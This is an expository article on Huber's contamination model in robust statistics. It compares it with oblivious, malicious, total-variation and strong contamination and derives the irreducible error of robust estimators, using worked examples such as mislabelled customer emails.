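# Huber's contamination model as a framework for learning under arbitrary noise: what its generality buys and costs

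## What Huber's contamination model says

Huber's contamination model describes data that come mostly, but not entirely, from the source an analyst has in mind. The Swiss statistician Peter Huber introduced it in 1964, and it has since become the standard way to ask how well anyone can estimate a quantity or train a classifier when some share of the data is wrong in a way nobody can describe. Robust statistics is the branch of statistics that studies such questions.

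The model fits on one line. Each observation is an independent draw from the distribution

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

P is the clean distribution, which the analyst wants to learn about. Q is the contaminating distribution, which can be any distribution. The number ε (epsilon) is the corrupted fraction, usually between zero and one half. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, interpret the formula as a process in which each observation is an outlier drawn from Q with probability ε and an inlier drawn from P with probability 1 − ε. The analyst sees the observations but doesn't know which are outliers.

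Suppose a firm pays people to label 10,000 customer emails as "complaint" or "other" to train a program that will sort later emails. Each observation is an email paired with its label. P is the distribution of genuine customer emails paired with the labels a careful reader would give them. With ε = 0.05, about 500 of the 10,000 pairs come from other sources, such as test messages, emails from another firm's inbox, labels a worker clicked without reading, and fake complaints planted by a competitor. The number of these pairs is random, with a standard deviation of about 22. Q is their combined distribution, and the firm does not need to know the sources or their proportions.

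Q does not have to consist of mistakes. Bateni and Dalalyan give the example of an election poll in which some participants hide their true opinion. *A Unified Framework for Robust Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation* (2026) applies the model to clinical trials, where Q stands for participants whose outcomes follow a different distribution from the majority's, even though the randomisation worked. Those outcomes are real, but they don't belong to the population that P describes.

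### The mean and the median

Even a small fraction of corrupted data can shift the mean a long way. Suppose P is the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q puts every corrupted observation at 100. With ε = 0.05, the mean of the mixture is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5. An analyst who uses the sample mean to estimate the mean of P will therefore be off by five standard deviations, even with unlimited data. If the corrupted values were at 1,000,000, the mean would be 50,000.

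The median is the value with half of the probability below it. All the corrupted observations lie far above it, so that lower half comes only from clean observations. The median b therefore solves 0.95 × Φ(b) = 0.5, where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below b. This gives Φ(b) ≈ 0.526 and b ≈ 0.066. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, derives the general formula, Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), and notes that the median shifts most when Q has all its mass on one side. The shift is the same 0.066 whether the corrupted observations are at 3, 100 or 1,000,000.

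Anyone would notice values of 100 and could delete them before averaging. Corrupted values around 3 are harder to spot because a few clean values also fall there, and they still move the mean by 0.15, more than twice the shift in the median. Loh lists further problems with cleaning the data first. Recognising an outlier already takes a reasonably robust estimate of the centre, several outliers can mask one another, and wrong decisions about what to keep leave a data set that is still not normally distributed.

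The 0.066 error from contamination is small, but it does not shrink as the sample grows. At roughly 400 observations, the median's random sampling error is about the same size, and with more observations, contamination causes the larger error.

### Where the model came from

In a 1960 paper on sampling from contaminated distributions, the statistician John Tukey argued that even mild contamination is worth worrying about. He mixed a standard normal distribution with a small fraction of draws from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reports that at 10% contamination the mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, which means that the best estimator for that mixture would need only about 70% as much data for the same precision. Per observation, the mean's variance rises from 1 to 1.8, while the median's rises only from 1.57 to 1.80,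 so the mean loses its advantage over the median.

Contamination affects measures of spread at a smaller ε. On exactly normal data, the standard deviation is more efficient than the mean absolute deviation, which has a relative efficiency of 88%. In Tukey's mixture, the mean absolute deviation becomes more efficient once ε reaches 0.0018 (Huber's corrected value), or fewer than two observations in a thousand. Hampel found far higher error rates in real data from engineering, medicine and seismology, and concluded that 5–10% wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception". His figures are half a century old, but they are why a value like ε = 0.05 is not pessimistic.

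In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002), Huber noted that Simon Newcomb had described measurement errors with mixtures of normal distributions in 1886, before Tukey did. Tukey was apparently the first to see how badly some standard procedures respond to deviations that look negligible. He focused on "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality" because gross departures would be noticed anyway. He left most of the mathematical theory to others.

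Tukey had studied one particular contaminant. Huber's 1964 paper kept the normal distribution for the clean part but let the contaminating distribution be unknown, to represent measurements of which a known fraction ε has gross errors. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to hold approximately.

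The same paper notes that the parameter is not uniquely determined, a difficulty that has persisted in the subject. The same observed distribution can be a bell curve centred at 0 plus some contamination, or a bell curve centred slightly to the right plus different contamination. Huber considered this ambiguity small when ε is small, and rather irrelevant in practice, but awkward for the theory. One of his solutions was to assume symmetric distributions, which fixes the centre but not the spread. Classical results about the model are worth checking for this assumption, because it excludes much of the contamination that "arbitrary" would otherwise include.

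### What "arbitrary" covers, and what it leaves out

Q can be a single point, as in the example above, a distribution with such heavy tails that it has no mean, or a distribution that closely resembles P. Someone who knows P and the analyst's method can design Q to do the most damage. When the data are pairs of an input and an outcome, Q is a distribution over pairs, so the wrong labels may depend on an email's text in any way. Every planted email could contain the word "refund" and carry the label "other", and a program that trains on the data might learn that rule. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) lets contamination affect both the input and the outcome in regression, and *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) does the same for prediction intervals.

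All the same, the model makes several assumptions, and they are easy to overlook next to so much freedom.

Huber's contamination model needs a correct model for the clean distribution, P. If 95% of the values in a dataset are near 0 and 5% are at 100, they could be contaminated measurements of something whose true value is 0, or clean records of insurance claims with a true mean of 5. Only a prior assumption about P can distinguish the two cases. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) note in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that estimating a mean from corrupted data is impossible without some restriction on the clean distribution. Hampel gives incomes as a case where robust methods do not apply if the goal is to estimate the average, because the rare large values contribute to it.

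The draws must also be independent, and all the corrupted ones must come from the same Q. A worker who misreads the instructions and mislabels a whole afternoon's batch violates independence, because the errors arrive together. So does an attacker who inspects the collected data before choosing which emails to alter. In Huber's model, as Diakonikolas and Kane put it, the adversary is oblivious to the clean data and can only add outliers.

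The restriction against removing good data means that, whatever Q is, every event keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the probability it had under P. If 4% of genuine emails are complaints in Spanish and ε = 0.05, correctly labelled Spanish complaints must make up at least 3.8% of the observed data. A worker who cannot read Spanish and marks all of them as "other" gets only 4% of the labels wrong, less than the 5% the model allows for, but the model does not cover this case because no correctly labelled Spanish complaints remain. Stronger models, in which an adversary may delete or alter chosen points, do cover it. This is probably the most important limit to know about when judging a claim of robustness to "arbitrary noise", since human errors often concentrate on particular kinds of input.

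The model also does not allow a small error in every observation. Hampel separates gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, from local inaccuracies, such as rounding. If a clinic rounds every body temperature to the nearest degree, no reading is far off, but none is an exact draw from a continuous P, so the corrupted fraction under the model is 100%.

### Concepts for measuring success

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The observed mixture is always within ε of P by this measure. If 30% of genuine emails are complaints, 5% contamination can move the observed share to anywhere from 28.5% to 33.5%. However, a distribution within ε of P is not always a Huber mixture with that ε. In the Spanish example, the observed distribution is within 0.04 of the clean one but is not a Huber mixture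 with ε = 0.05.

An estimator is *minimax* if its worst-case error is the smallest possible. In Chen and colleagues' formulation, an estimator's worst-case error is its largest expected error over all true parameters and all choices of Q. A minimax guarantee holds for every Q, including harmless ones, so it can overstate the error on data with mild corruption. More than half of a sample may be corrupted by chance, and Bateni and Dalalyan prove that this possibility alone makes the worst-case expected error infinite for every estimator when the parameter can take values arbitrarily far apart. Many results therefore guarantee a small error with high probability instead of a small expected error.

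An estimator is *consistent* if its estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows. The mean and the median are both consistent on clean normal data, but neither is under the contamination in the example, where the mean settles at 5 and the median at 0.066. With extra knowledge about the outliers, an estimator can be consistent despite them. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) shows that when a fixed share of the sample is outliers, the median is inconsistent if they all lie on one side. It also shows that an estimator named after Tukey, which ignores very distant points, is consistent if the outliers move ever further from the centre as the sample grows. Huber's model makes no such assumption about Q.

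*Efficiency* measures how much precision a robust estimator keeps on clean data. It is the best achievable variance divided by the estimator's variance. For the median of normal data it is 1/1.57, or about 64%, so a median of 1,000 clean observations is about as precise as a mean of 640.

The *breakdown point* is the smallest corrupted fraction that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It is zero for the mean, because a single corrupted observation is enough, and one half for the median in large samples. The measure is crude because an estimate can shift a lot without breaking down. By Loh's formula, 40% contamination can shift the median of standard normal data by 0.97 standard deviations, and this doesn't count as breakdown. Huber thought that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% was as foolish as uncritically using a procedure with a breakdown point below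 5%.

In machine learning, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing, from a set of candidate rules, the one with the fewest errors or the lowest average loss on the training data. The sample mean is an example, because it is the number with the smallest average squared distance to the data. ERM treats all training examples alike, including the 500 bad emails.

The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how rich a set of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. For example, one set contains the rules "an email is a complaint if it is longer than t words", one for each t. A single email can get either label, depending on t. For two emails of different lengths, no t makes the shorter one a complaint and the longer one not, so the VC dimension is 1. Classifiers that divide a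 plane with a straight line have VC dimension 3. Richer sets need more data. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) constructs noise-tolerant learning algorithms that need a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension.

### The Huber loss

Many people first meet Huber's name through the Huber loss, a standard option in machine-learning software. The contamination model describes how data arise, whereas the loss is a formula for penalising errors. Both come from the same 1964 paper, where the loss defines the best estimator for one version of the contamination problem. The penalty for an error x is x²/2 if |x| is at most some threshold k, and k(|x| − k/2) otherwise. It is therefore quadratic for small errors, as for the mean, and linear for large ones, as for the median. The resulting estimate approaches the mean as k becomes very large and the median as k approaches zero.

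The Huber loss and Huber's contamination model can each be used without the other. *LARP* (2025), a paper on filtering data before training, analyses estimators based on the Huber loss against an adversary who inspects the sample and replaces chosen points, which Huber's model rules out. Chen and colleagues build estimators for Huber's model from pairwise tests between candidate distributions, without the Huber loss. Training with the loss does not by itself protect against everything the model permits. In regression, it limits the influence of a very wrong outcome, but an extreme input can still pull the fitted line towards itself, and Q may corrupt both inputs and outcomes.

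## Choosing a description of the corruption

Huber's model is one of several ways to describe corrupted data, and a guarantee that holds under one description can fail under another. Three questions about how the data came together usually settle the choice:

- Can the corruption remove good data, or does it only add bad data?
- Can it react to the sample, or does it follow a pattern that existed before the sampling began?
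- Can it affect the inputs, or only the labels or outcomes?

Each "yes" gives the corruption more freedom. A guarantee against freer corruption is safer but can mean lower accuracy or require more data or computing time, so the analyst wants the most restrictive description that still covers what may have happened.

### Five descriptions

*Oblivious noise* is the most restricted of the five. It comes from regression and corrupts outcomes independently of the inputs. Suppose a utility predicts electricity use from outdoor temperature, and a faulty radio link adds a spurious amount to 5% of the meter readings, regardless of temperature. The errors around the true line then follow (1 − ε)N(0, σ²) + εQ at every temperature. If the link instead replaced those readings with zero, the noise would not be oblivious, because the size of the error would depend on electricity use, which varies with temperature.

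*Huber contamination* can affect inputs too. If 5% of the utility's records belong to another company's customers in a warmer region, both the temperatures and the readings in those records are wrong. These records occur independently of the others and do not replace any particular kind of good record.

Under *malicious noise*, each example has probability ε of going to an adversary, who may replace it with anything. The adversary knows the earlier examples but not the later ones, and does not choose which examples to corrupt. This model would fit a firm that sends each email to a random labelling account, if a competitor controlled 5% of the accounts and could see what the others had already submitted.

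*Total-variation contamination* means that the observations are independent draws from some distribution within total variation distance ε of P. Equivalently, each clean observation is altered with an overall probability of at most ε, and whether it is altered may depend on its own value but not on the rest of the sample. The worker who marks every Spanish complaint as "other" is an example. The description doesn't require an adversary, and *Robust Statistics*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), points out that it also covers the case where a statistician's assumed family of distributions is slightly wrong.

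*Strong contamination* lets an adversary look at the whole clean sample, pick an ε fraction of the observations and replace them with any values. An employee with write access to the finished file of 10,000 emails could do this by editing the 500 that matter most. Learning theorists call this nasty noise, though they usually let the number of replacements be random, with mean εn.

The corruption models used in statistical estimation grew stronger over time. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) traces this development from Huber's 1964 mixture to total-variation contamination, which Huber introduced a year later, and then to the strong contamination model used in computer science over the past decade.

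A guarantee against strong contamination covers the other four, given a small allowance in ε because the number of corrupted observations is random in the others. Bahng and Zhang allow 2ε in their proof for the total-variation case. Total-variation contamination includes Huber contamination, which includes oblivious noise. Malicious noise also includes Huber contamination, since the adversary could draw every replacement from Q. Neither malicious noise nor total-variation contamination includes the other, because the malicious adversary can react to earlier examples and total-variation contamination can remove a chosen kind of good data.

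For human errors, the choice between Huber's model and total-variation contamination often depends on whether the error rate is a maximum or an average. If every kind of email has at most a 5% chance of corruption, at least 95% of each kind survives, and Huber's model fits with ε = 0.05. If 5% is only the average and the errors concentrate on some kinds of email, total-variation contamination fits with ε = 0.05, but Huber's model needs ε to be the highest rate for any kind, which is 100% for the Spanish complaints.

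The names of these models are used inconsistently. Bahng and Zhang introduce "strong contamination (also known as Huber contamination)" for an adversary who sees the sample and replaces any εn points, but later list Huber's mixture separately as the weakest model. An algorithm that withstands the strong adversary also withstands Huber's mixture, but one with a proof only for the mixture may fail against the employee who edits the file. Impossibility results carry over the opposite way, from the mixture to the strong model. "Oblivious" is also ambiguous. In regression it describes noise that does not depend on the inputs, but in work on adversaries it describes one who decides on the corruption before the sample exists. Below, "committed" describes that adversary, and "adaptive" describes one who sees the sample first.

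### Removing good data

Huber contamination adds bad data but leaves the good data in the sample, where a learner with enough time can look for them. In *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) compare adding data with removing it when the task is to estimate an entire distribution from a known class. They call a class learnable if, for any desired accuracy, some finite sample size works for every distribution in it. They show that every learnable class stays learnable under Huber contamination, with an error of at most 2ε plus an amount that vanishes with more data. If the corruption removes data instead, then for some classes that are learnable from clean data, no constant multiple of ε bounds the error.

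The positive result relies on a brute-force search. The learner tries every subset of a fixed size, chosen small enough that at least one subset contains no bad data. It estimates a distribution from each subset, then uses a standard selection method to find a candidate that fits well. Even with 100 observations, five of them bad, there are about 75 million subsets to try, so the theorem shows that learning is possible but doesn't provide a practical way to do it.

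In a simplified version of the counterexample, a learner draws from a pack of equally likely numbered cards, whose numbers can be any finite set, however large. One draw in a hundred gives the pack's name instead of a number, and a catalogue lists the contents of every pack. A learner who draws 500 times has a more than 99% chance of seeing the name and so identifying the pack exactly. Removing that 1% of the probability eliminates the name. The learner must then infer the contents from the numbers alone, and no fixed sample size is enough, because the pack may hold far more numbers than the learner has drawn. Under Huber contamination, Q could add false names, but the true name would still turn up, and the learner could check each named pack against the numbers. The full construction combines infinitely many such classes with ever rarer names, which is why the damage can be any multiple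 of ε.

No real data set looks quite like this, but one in which a few confirmed frauds provide most of the information would have a similar weakness. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that a class that remains learnable under removal remains learnable when the corruption can also add data. In distribution learning, then, only removal can make a learnable class unlearnable.

### Reacting to the sample

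Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that an adaptive adversary, who reads the data before corrupting it, has only a limited advantage over one who commits to a corruption beforehand, and that a simple change to the algorithm neutralises this advantage. Suppose an algorithm works on n examples against a committed adversary. The analyst collects a larger number m and lets the adaptive adversary corrupt them. Because the adversary doesn't know which examples the algorithm will use, the analyst can then pick n of them at random and run the same algorithm on those.

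A single committed adversary cannot always imitate an adaptive one. If a fair coin is tossed repeatedly and ε = 1/2, an adaptive adversary can change every toss that landed on the less common side, so that the sample is all heads or all tails, each with probability one half. No single corrupted coin reproduces this, even with random subsampling. A random choice between two committed adversaries does, if one uses a coin that always lands heads and the other a coin that always lands tails. Blanc and Valiant prove that after subsampling, some random choice among committed adversaries always comes close to imitating the adaptive one. An algorithm that withstands each committed adversary also withstands a random choice among them.

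The required m is of order n⁴(ln k)²/γ⁴, where γ is the largest change in any outcome's probability that the analyst will accept, and k is the number of values, including the original, that the adversary can give to any one observation. For flipping a binary label or deleting an observation, k is 2. Even then, n = 1,000 and γ = 0.1 give about 5 × 10¹⁵ examples before multiplying by the unknown constant, so the formula is impractical for planning a study. Some increase in sample size is unavoidable, though. Blanc and Valiant give the example of estimating how many equally likely items, K, a source contains. About √K draws are enough when a committed adversary removes data, but about K are necessary when an adaptive one does.

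The theorem compares adversaries who can make the same kinds of change. It pairs strong contamination with total-variation contamination, and Huber's model with an adaptive version that adds points after seeing the clean ones. Malicious noise lies between the two versions of Huber's model, so it is equivalent to both. If a polynomial increase in data is acceptable, Huber contamination and malicious noise form one group, and total-variation and strong contamination form another. Only adversaries in the second group can remove clean points, so the first question to settle is usually whether the corruption can remove data.

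The bound on m grows with the number of possible observations, and the equivalence can fail when that number is infinite. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) prove this in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* by finding a class that is learnable under Huber contamination but not when an adaptive adversary adds the bad points. In the card example, an adversary who has seen the sample can add the name of a false pack that contains every number drawn so far. A committed adversary has to name the false pack in advance, and later draws will show that it is false.

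Hypothesis testing is a less contrived exception. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, study how many samples it takes to decide whether a normal distribution in d dimensions has mean zero or a mean at least a distance a from zero, in an unknown direction. Clean data require about √d/a² samples. Against an adaptive adversary, the number is the larger of √d/a² and dε²/a⁴. For a committed adversary the formula is more complicated, and the number is sometimes much smaller. With a million dimensions, a = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it takes about 100,000 samples for clean data, 1,000,000 for the adaptive adversary and 215,000 for the committed one. The test uses the length of the sum of all observations. An adaptive adversary can line up the bad points with the sum of the good ones, whereas points chosen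 in advance are almost perpendicular to that sum in high dimensions. The gap remains even when the adaptive adversary can only add points.

Canonne and colleagues point out that a gap of this kind would make secrecy a partial defence, because an attacker who cannot see the training data has to choose the corruption in advance. But they also give strong evidence that every test that runs in feasible time needs the larger number of samples even against such an attacker, and the gap does not exist for estimating the mean. Blanc and Valiant likewise conclude that hiding the data adds little robustness, so secrecy is not a good reason for choosing a weaker model.

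When the test is between two fully specified distributions, the choice of description matters less and the value of ε matters more. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows that total-variation contamination at ε needs at most a constant times as many samples as Huber contamination at 2ε, and that an adaptive adversary is no worse than a committed one with a slightly larger ε. For some pairs of distributions, however, even a tiny relative increase in ε raises the required sample size by a polynomial factor. A test that assumes slightly too small an ε can have two error probabilities that add up to nearly 1, which is about as bad as guessing.

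### Malicious noise against nasty noise

In classification, strong contamination, or nasty noise, differs from malicious noise in that the adversary can remove chosen examples and sees the entire sample. With unlimited computing time the difference hardly matters, because empirical risk minimisation gets the error down to a constant multiple of ε under both, as Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* But empirical risk minimisation is often computationally infeasible for rich sets of classifiers, so they ask whether the difference matters for efficient learners, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

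Whether nasty noise is harder to handle than malicious noise depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution of inputs. If it must, efficient learning under malicious noise implies efficient learning under nasty noise at the same noise rate ε. If the error under malicious noise is e, the error under nasty noise is at most e(1 − ε) + ε, up to a factor of 1.01.

The proof uses Huber's model as an intermediate step. A learner that tolerates malicious noise also tolerates Huber contamination, since a malicious adversary can draw its corrupted examples from any Q. The proof then turns total-variation contamination into Huber contamination of a different clean distribution. For example, Huber's model does not cover the mislabelled Spanish complaints, which are 4% of the emails, when the clean distribution is all the firm's emails. It does cover them when the clean distribution is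 the firm's emails without the Spanish complaints, because the mislabelled ones are then an added 4%.

A learner that works for every input distribution works for this one too. If its error there is 5%, its error on all the firm's emails is at most 0.05 × 0.96 + 0.04 = 8.8%. This is still a guarantee, but the 0.04 term allows the classifier to get every Spanish complaint wrong.

Blanc and Valiant's subsampling then extends the proof from total-variation contamination to nasty noise. On its own, it needs far too much data when the acceptable probability of failure is very small. The usual remedy is to train several classifiers on separate parts of the data and pick the one that does best on a held-out part. Blanc and colleagues show that this can fail under nasty noise, because an adversary who has seen all the parts can coordinate the corruption across them, and they devise a more careful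 procedure. The same problem can affect any held-out set taken from a tampered file.

The step that changes the clean distribution does not work for a learner designed for one fixed distribution of inputs, and for such learners the equivalence fails badly. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under this assumption, for any number r, however large, there are a set of classifiers and a noise rate ε such that, when all inputs are equally likely, an efficient algorithm learns accurately under malicious noise at rate ε, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate ε/r.

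In the construction, the labels of some inputs encode a secret key, and the labels of the rest look random to anyone without the key. A malicious adversary can add a false label for a key input, but the correct label is usually still in the sample, so the learner can detect the contradiction and treat that part of the key as unreliable. A nasty adversary can replace the correct example and leave no contradiction. Because the code uses few 1s, the adversary can change them all to 0s by corrupting a small fraction of the sample, which leaves the same string of zeros whatever the key was.

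Contradictions are therefore useful evidence, but many algorithms don't use them. Blanc and colleagues say that an algorithm *ignores contradictory examples* if adding the same input twice, once with each label, never changes its output. For these algorithms, the gap between malicious and nasty noise is at most a factor of two. An efficient algorithm of this type that tolerates malicious noise at 10% yields an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 5%. The factor is two because a malicious adversary needs two corrupted examples to imitate one replacement, one to cancel the good example and one to supply the bad one. Under the same cryptographic assumption, no smaller factor works in general.

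These separations use artificial sets of classifiers, and it is an open question whether any natural problem shows a large gap. Still, a claim of robustness to malicious noise for, say, normally distributed inputs may not hold against an attacker who can choose which examples to edit.

### Corrupting the inputs

Sometimes the inputs are trustworthy and only the labels or outcomes are in doubt, as when a hospital's scans are genuine but the diagnoses may be wrong. In classification, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) distinguishes malicious noise, which can affect both inputs and labels, from two kinds of noise that affect only labels, one adversarial and one random.

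In regression, clean inputs help in theory. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, study clean inputs with outcomes that are each corrupted with probability ε, where the wrong value may depend on the input. For a fixed ε, an estimator of the regression line can be consistent in this setting, but none is consistent under Huber contamination. With a single input variable, the analyst can keep only the observations with large inputs, where an error in the slope produces the largest discrepancy in the outcome. Under Huber contamination, the distribution Q could place false points in that region.

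With many input variables, their estimator is too slow to compute, and they prove statistical query lower bounds that suggest no efficient algorithm can obtain the benefit of clean inputs. The benefit also disappears in a related model that limits the number of corrupted outcomes but doesn't require them to be chosen at random. Under oblivious noise, consistent estimation is possible even when most outcomes are corrupted, but Diakonikolas and colleagues consider that model quite restricted in practice. Clean inputs alone are therefore a weak reason to expect a much better estimate from a feasible method. The analyst also needs grounds for believing that the errors are unrelated to the inputs.

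### Matching the description to the data

The table gives the weakest of the five descriptions that covers each situation, before any subsampling. Any rate in the last column is the ε to use.

| How the data came together | Weakest adequate description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty link adds random amounts to some outcomes, whatever the inputs | Oblivious noise | Inputs are clean and the errors do not depend on them |
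| Records from another source enter at a steady rate | Huber contamination | Whole records are wrong, but no kind of good record disappears |
| Labellers work independently and err on at most 5% of every kind of input | Huber contamination | At least 95% of each kind survives; use the highest rate |
| An attacker controls a random share of accounts and sees earlier submissions | Malicious noise | The attacker reacts to the past but cannot choose which examples to replace |
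| Labellers work independently and err on 5% of inputs overall, mostly of a few kinds | Total-variation contamination | Some kinds of good data may vanish; use the average rate |
| People in some groups respond to a survey less often | Total-variation contamination | Good data are missing selectively |
| The assumed family of distributions is slightly wrong | Total-variation contamination | The true distribution is close to the family but outside it |
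| One worker misreads the instructions for a whole batch | Strong contamination | The errors arrive together, so the draws are not independent |
| An outsider reads a public data set and then adds records | Strong contamination | The additions react to the whole sample; the model also allows removal, which is more than necessary |
| An insider edits chosen records in the finished file | Strong contamination | The insider sees everything and can replace the most useful data |
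| An instrument rounds every value | None of the five | Every observation is slightly wrong, so ε would be 100% |

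## Calculating the error that more data cannot remove

Before collecting any data, an analyst who has chosen a description of the corruption and a value for ε can calculate the best accuracy any method could achieve. Part of the error shrinks as the sample grows, but the rest, called the irreducible error, does not. An analyst who needs more accuracy than the irreducible error allows has to reduce the corruption or assume more about the data.

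The calculation for Huber's model uses the fact that if two different true values can produce exactly the same observed distribution, no method can tell from the data which is correct. Any estimate must then be off by at least half the distance between them in one of the two cases.

### When two clean distributions produce the same data

Suppose the clean distribution is either P₁ or P₂, with densities p₁ and p₂, and let t be the total variation distance between them. In four steps, we can construct a contamination for each so that the observed data have the same distribution in both cases.

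1. At every point, take the higher of the two curves. The area under this upper outline is 1 + t, because the area under p₁ is 1 and the part of p₂ that rises above p₁ adds t.
2. Multiply the outline by 1 − ε. Its area becomes (1 − ε)(1 + t), which equals 1 if t = ε/(1 − ε). The scaled outline is then the density of a distribution, M.
3. Subtract (1 − ε)p₁ from the density of M. The difference is never negative, because the outline is never below p₁, and its area is 1 − (1 − ε) = ε. Dividing it by ε gives the density of a contaminating distribution, Q₁.
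4. Do the same with p₂ to obtain Q₂.

By construction, (1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ and (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂ both equal M. If t is smaller than ε/(1 − ε), the scaled outline has an area below 1, and adding the same extra probability mass to both contaminations brings the area to 1. If t is larger, no choice of contaminations works, because equal mixtures would require (1 − ε)(P₁ − P₂) = ε(Q₂ − Q₁), and Q₁ and Q₂ cannot differ by more than 1 in total variation.

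Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the quantities of interest under P₁ and P₂, such as their means. For any sample from M, the estimate's distance from θ₁ plus its distance from θ₂ is at least the distance between θ₁ and θ₂. Averaged over samples, the error must therefore be at least half that distance under P₁ or under P₂, regardless of the sample size.

When the target is a single number, an error of half the largest such distance is also attainable with unlimited data. The analyst then knows M exactly and can, in principle, list every clean distribution that some contamination would turn into M. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, call a set of possible pre-contamination distributions a rectification set. Any two distributions on the list are within ε/(1 − ε) of each other, so their target values span no more than that largest distance. The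 midpoint of that range is therefore within half the distance of the true value.

### A normal mean with 5% contamination

The curves of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means Δ apart cross halfway between the means, so their total variation distance is 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1. With ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.0526. Setting the distance equal to the threshold gives Φ(Δ/2) ≈ 0.526, so Δ/2 ≈ 0.066 and Δ ≈ 0.132. After contamination, data with a true mean of 0 and data with a true mean of 0.132 can therefore have the same distribution, so no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.066.

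The contamination that achieves this includes few extreme values, so an analyst who deletes them would remove hardly any of the corrupted data. If the true mean is 0, all the corrupted values lie above 0.066. They are most common around 1, and only about 1% of them exceed 3. If the true mean is 0.132, the corrupted values are the mirror image, below 0.066.

The distribution M is symmetric around 0.066, so its median is off by 0.066 whichever mean is correct. The general formula for Δ/2 is Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), which is also Loh's formula for the largest shift that contamination can cause in the median. The median therefore has the smallest possible worst-case error with unlimited data, for every ε below one half. That error is roughly 1.25ε for small ε, and is about 0.013 at 1% contamination, 0.14 at 10% and 0.32 at 20%. As ε approaches one half, the threshold ε/(1 − ε) approaches 1, any two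 normal distributions become indistinguishable, and the error grows without limit.

On clean data, the median's sampling error is about 1.25/√n, which falls to 0.066 at about n = 360. When 5% of the observations are corrupted and lie away from the centre, fewer observations are near the median, and the sampling error is closer to 1.32/√n. Reaching 0.066 then takes about 400 observations, the figure in the opening example.

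Beyond that point, more data soon stops reducing the error by much. The worst-case root mean squared error is about 0.067 with 10,000 observations and 0.066 with a million. Reducing ε from 5% to 4%, by correcting about 100 of the 10,000 observations, lowers the irreducible error to 0.052. No sample size can bring the error down to 0.05 unless ε is below about 3.8%.

The same reasoning shows how much the irreducible error grows under total-variation contamination, a more cautious description of the corruption that also allows good data to be removed. If P₁ and P₂ are within 2ε of each other, an observed distribution halfway between them is within ε of both, so the threshold is almost twice as high as under Huber contamination. For a normal mean with ε = 0.05, the irreducible error rises from 0.066 to 0.126, and the median again attains it.

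### The general rule

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2017) extends this argument to any family of clean distributions. Its central quantity is the *modulus of continuity*, ω(ε), the largest distance between two parameter values whose clean distributions are within ε/(1 − ε) of each other in total variation. For the normal mean with ε = 0.05, it is 0.132. Chen and colleagues credit the idea to David Donoho and Richard Liu's work on estimation without contamination.

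Up to a constant factor that does not depend on n or ε, the worst-case error under contamination is at least the larger of the clean-data error and the modulus. The bound includes the clean-data error because Q may equal P, in which case the data are clean, and it includes the modulus because of the four steps above.

This lower limit holds for any family of clean distributions. In their general decision theory, Chen and colleagues prove that an estimator can reach it under two conditions. The first is that error is measured by the total variation distance between the estimated and true clean distributions, or by something equivalent. The second is that the parameter space is *totally bounded*, which means that for any chosen precision, some finite list of candidates includes one that close to each possible clean distribution.

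Their estimator is a tournament among the candidates on such a list. To compare two candidates, it calculates the probability each assigns to the set of values where the first has the higher density. The candidate whose probability is closer to the observed share of the data in that set wins, and the estimate is the candidate with the most wins. Contamination can change the probability of any set by at most ε, however extreme the corrupted observations are. By contrast, a single extreme value can decide a likelihood ratio, the standard way to compare two candidates on clean data. The list is usually far too long for the tournament to be practical.

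A normal mean that could be any number fails the second condition, because no finite list comes close to every possibility, but other methods cover that case. In d dimensions, with independent coordinates of unit variance, Chen and colleagues show that the best possible error is of order √(d/n) or ε, whichever is larger. Tukey's multivariate version of the median achieves this when ε is below one fifth. Its contamination term does not grow with the number of dimensions, whereas the simpler method of taking the median of each coordinate separately gives an error of order ε√d. However, Tukey's version is difficult to compute in many dimensions.

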